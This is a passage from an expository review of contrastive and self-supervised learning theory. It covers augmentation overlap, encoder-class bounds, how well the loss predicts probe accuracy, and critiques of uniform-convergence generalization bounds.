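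The sharpest contrast came from "hash pixels", which replaced 16 pixels of every view with a 128-bit code identifying the original image it was computed from. The transformer and the Mixer reached much lower contrastive losses than the ResNet, but their accuracy was close to chance. The ResNet made little use of the code and classified well, although its loss was far from the minimum. All losses were measured on images outside the training set, so overfitting does not explain the difference.

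Even with the full augmentations, an encoder can have a low loss and poor accuracy. Saunshi and colleagues showed this by subtracting the class average from every ResNet representation before computing the loss, which let the network match views without keeping the classes apart. The method is impractical for training because it requires labels, and it assumes that a view determines its class. But it shows that a low loss with standard augmentations does not guarantee good accuracy.

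Similar differences appeared on AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics. The simplest encoder, which averages the vectors of an article's words, reached about 90% accuracy with every augmentation, although its contrastive loss was somewhat higher than the other models'. When the augmentation dropped 30% of the words, a transformer achieved a very low loss but failed to classify the topics. When each view was one half of the article, a recurrent network also failed.

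Allowing the full article as a third kind of view made both models succeed. Overlap does not easily explain this, because adding the full text makes it less likely that two articles share a view. In a two-dimensional version with dropped words, the trained transformer mapped all views of an article to nearly the same point but spread the points of each topic in the same pattern, roughly as the scrambling proof describes.

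### Do real augmentations overlap enough?

Real images seem to share few views, even approximately, which weakens one possible defence of the earlier theory. Saunshi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise which of 5,000 images in a CIFAR-10 class a new view came from. It was right more than 99.5% of the time, with or without cropping.

If a classifier can identify a view's source image with error ε, the quantity 1 − λ_{d+1} in the bound of HaoChen and colleagues is at most 2ε/(1 − d/N). With ε = 0.005, d = 128 and N = 5,000, it is at most 0.0103. The first term of the bound is then at least 390 times the label disagreement α, so the bound is vacuous unless fewer than one view in 390 is ambiguous between classes.

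This test is inconclusive because the theory's graph covers the whole population, and a crop that is easy to trace among 5,000 photographs may be impossible to trace among billions. The similar curves of the three architectures under full augmentation also fit the view that architecture matters less when augmentations are strong.

Despite this dispute, both sides agree that a low contrastive loss alone does not guarantee good downstream accuracy. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* gives a counterexample in which the views of each image coincide perfectly and the representations spread evenly over the sphere, yet classification is no better than guessing. The paper addresses this by adding a condition on the augmentations, whereas Saunshi and colleagues take the encoder class into account.

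Two papers from 2026 make the role of the views more precise. *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (Luthra, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) studies a loss that aligns two views while keeping the coordinates of the representation uncorrelated. Its minimiser keeps the d functions of the input that agree best between views. The representation is useful for a binary task to the extent that a linear combination of these functions predicts the label. If they explain a share B of the label's variance, a classifier built from the averages of m labelled examples per class has an error of at most roughly 1 − B + d/m. With B = 0.9, d = 128 and m = 1,000, this is about 0.23.

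The same encoder can therefore do well on one task and badly on another. For example, an encoder trained on recoloured photographs of faces might preserve whether a person is smiling but lose hair colour. The theorem also requires the d-th function to be strictly more stable than the next one. When images share no views, this condition fails and the minimiser is not unique, as in the scrambling argument.

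*The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each image comes from a hidden point on a sphere. The encoder recovers the distances between these points under a standard model in which the positive can land anywhere on the sphere. But if the views always leave some hidden factors unchanged, an encoder that distorts the distances can have a strictly lower loss than any that preserves them. Under a corrected loss, encoders that preserve the distances also reach the minimum, but so do others, and which one is learned depends on the architecture. A linear probe can still work well on distorted distances, so this result does not by itself imply poor classification.

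### Putting the encoder class into the bound

HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, accept the criticism and extend it to nonlinear networks. They divide the views into m clusters and assume that each cluster has a single label. They use θ for the probability that a positive pair falls into two different clusters. A second number, β, constrains the encoder class. For every function that a linear probe on an encoder in the class could compute, the average squared difference between its values on positive pairs within each cluster must be at least β times the average for independent views from that cluster.

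If β is large, no encoder in the class can split a cluster into well-separated parts. The class must also contain an encoder that gives each cluster its own axis. For an encoder with d = m that minimises a version of the spectral loss within the class, the best linear probe then has a squared error of at most

(θ/β) · p_max/(p_min − θ)

where p_min and p_max are the probabilities of the smallest and largest clusters. With ten equal clusters, θ = 0.01 and β = 0.5, this is 0.022, and the error rate is at most twice that, or 4.4%.

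If no two images share a view, β is zero for the class of all functions, because some function in that class is constant on each image's views but differs between images. The bound is then infinite. A more limited class can have a large β on the same data.

HaoChen and Ma calculate how much this reduces the dimension needed in examples similar to the one with 50 coordinates. If augmentation leaves s of D coordinates unchanged and the label is one of them, a linear encoder needs only s dimensions for a probe to predict the label perfectly. If all functions are allowed, then at every dimension up to 2^{D−1}, which is more than 500 trillion for D = 50, some minimiser is useless for predicting the label. In another example, the informative part of the input is a patch of s numbers that can appear anywhere. With s = 4 and D = 1,000, a convolutional network needs 16 dimensions, while a fully connected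 one can fail with any number below 8,000.

The finite-sample version of the theorem also includes the Rademacher complexity of the encoder class. Restricting this class can therefore reduce the sampling gap, and it can also exclude scrambled encoders, which helps even with unlimited data.

The assumptions are hard to check for a real network. On CIFAR-10, HaoChen and Ma trained networks with m uncorrelated outputs and measured the average squared distance between two views, on a scale where unrelated inputs would be at most 2 apart. Between m = 10 and m = 300, the distance rose from 0.053 to 0.459 for a ResNet-101 and from 0.131 to 0.521 for a ResNet-18. They read this as evidence that the networks can form about ten well-separated clusters but not hundreds. Some rise is expected on almost any data, because a network with more outputs must also use less stable functions, and HaoChen and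 Ma call the test a crude substitute for measuring β.

The theorem also requires the encoder's output dimension to equal the number of clusters. With more dimensions, the encoder may use them for the wrong features and omit useful ones. Extending the result to that case and to the logistic loss remains an open problem. The effect of the optimiser, which was large in the two-layer networks, is also an open question.

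### How well the loss predicts accuracy in practice

Loss and accuracy could still be correlated in ordinary training, even if exceptions exist. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) reports measurements for a method related to contrastive learning, which trains encoders with a loss that has no negatives. One term of the loss pulls views of an image together, and the other pushes the representations towards a normal distribution with equal spread in all directions.

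They found a Spearman correlation of about 85% between this loss and linear-probe accuracy across runs with different learning rates, weight decay, training lengths and weights λ on the two parts. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so 100% here would mean that a lower loss always went with a higher accuracy. Runs with different λ minimise different losses, as do runs with different temperatures. Dividing the loss by λ^0.4 raised the correlation to nearly 99%. They chose the exponent by comparing several values against measured accuracy, so finding it required labels.

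A correlation across finished runs is weak evidence about what happens during a single run. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, trained small transformers with a reduced version of the LeJEPA method on synthetic images generated from three known factors. At each checkpoint, Kakati measured how much of each factor's variance a linear readout could explain. In nine of ten runs, this share dropped abruptly and never returned to its peak, while the training loss kept falling. The share explained at the lowest-loss checkpoint was a median of 0.21 below that at the best checkpoint, so choosing by loss was no better than taking the last checkpoint.

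Every epoch used freshly generated images, so memorising a fixed training set cannot explain the decline. Both views shared all three factors, so the loss did not reward discarding them. When Kakati partly redrew two of the factors between the views, none of the runs declined. With the recommended weight on the second part of the loss, three of ten runs declined.

Neither study measures a contrastive loss. Kakati also tried SimCLR's loss, but the encoder never moved away from its random starting point. The 85% figure is therefore encouraging for comparing LeJEPA runs, but it would be a mistake to apply it to InfoNCE, where the batch size and temperature also change the scale of the loss.

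### Doubts about uniform convergence itself

Scrambled encoders are a problem for the surrogate gap. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) raises a problem for the sampling gap, which uniform convergence is used to bound. The paper constructs classification problems in which gradient descent finds classifiers with test error below some small ε, but the bound on the gap from two-sided uniform convergence is larger than 1 − ε, even when the class contains only the low-error classifiers that gradient descent produces.

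A small linear example shows how this can happen. Labels are 1 or −1, and each input consists of a signal coordinate equal to 0.05 times its label and a million noise coordinates that form a random vector of length 1. One gradient step on 100 inputs gives weights proportional to the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. On a new input, the signal contributes 0.25 to the score in the right direction and the noise contributes only about ±0.01, so the classifier is practically always right.

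Reversing the noise vector of every training input gives a new sample that is just as likely as the old one. On each of the new inputs, the stored noise contributes −1 and the score becomes −0.75, so the classifier gets all 100 wrong. Thus, for each typical sample, the classifier trained on its mirror image has a true error near 0 but an error of 1 on that sample. The largest gap between true error and sample error in the class is therefore close to 1, even though the classifier that training selects has a true error near 0.

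In this example, the misleading classifiers have higher risk on the sample than their true risk, which is harmless if the goal is an upper bound on the true risk. But Rademacher complexity does not distinguish overestimates from underestimates, because it is the same for a class of losses and for their negatives. It is therefore large here too, and the standard bound is vacuous.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, respond by applying uniform convergence to a surrogate for the trained predictor. The surrogate fits the sample less closely but belongs to a class with uniformly small generalization gaps. They then bound the difference in risk between the surrogate and the trained predictor. In the linear example, the surrogate could keep the signal weight and drop the stored noise. It would make the same predictions as the trained classifier on practically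 all new inputs, and its class is tiny. For a deep encoder, such a surrogate would be hard to find.

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that the bounds also can't be defended by citing the classical theorem that a classification problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. Learnability in that theorem concerns every possible distribution. The puzzle in deep learning is about one algorithm on one distribution, where uniform convergence may still fail.

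The negative result also has limits. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes that uniform convergence may still work when gradient descent includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Saunshi and colleagues used weight decay in their CIFAR-10 runs, as do many other contrastive methods. The counterexamples also concern classifiers trained with labels, so they give reason to doubt contrastive bounds but don't prove that those bounds must fail.
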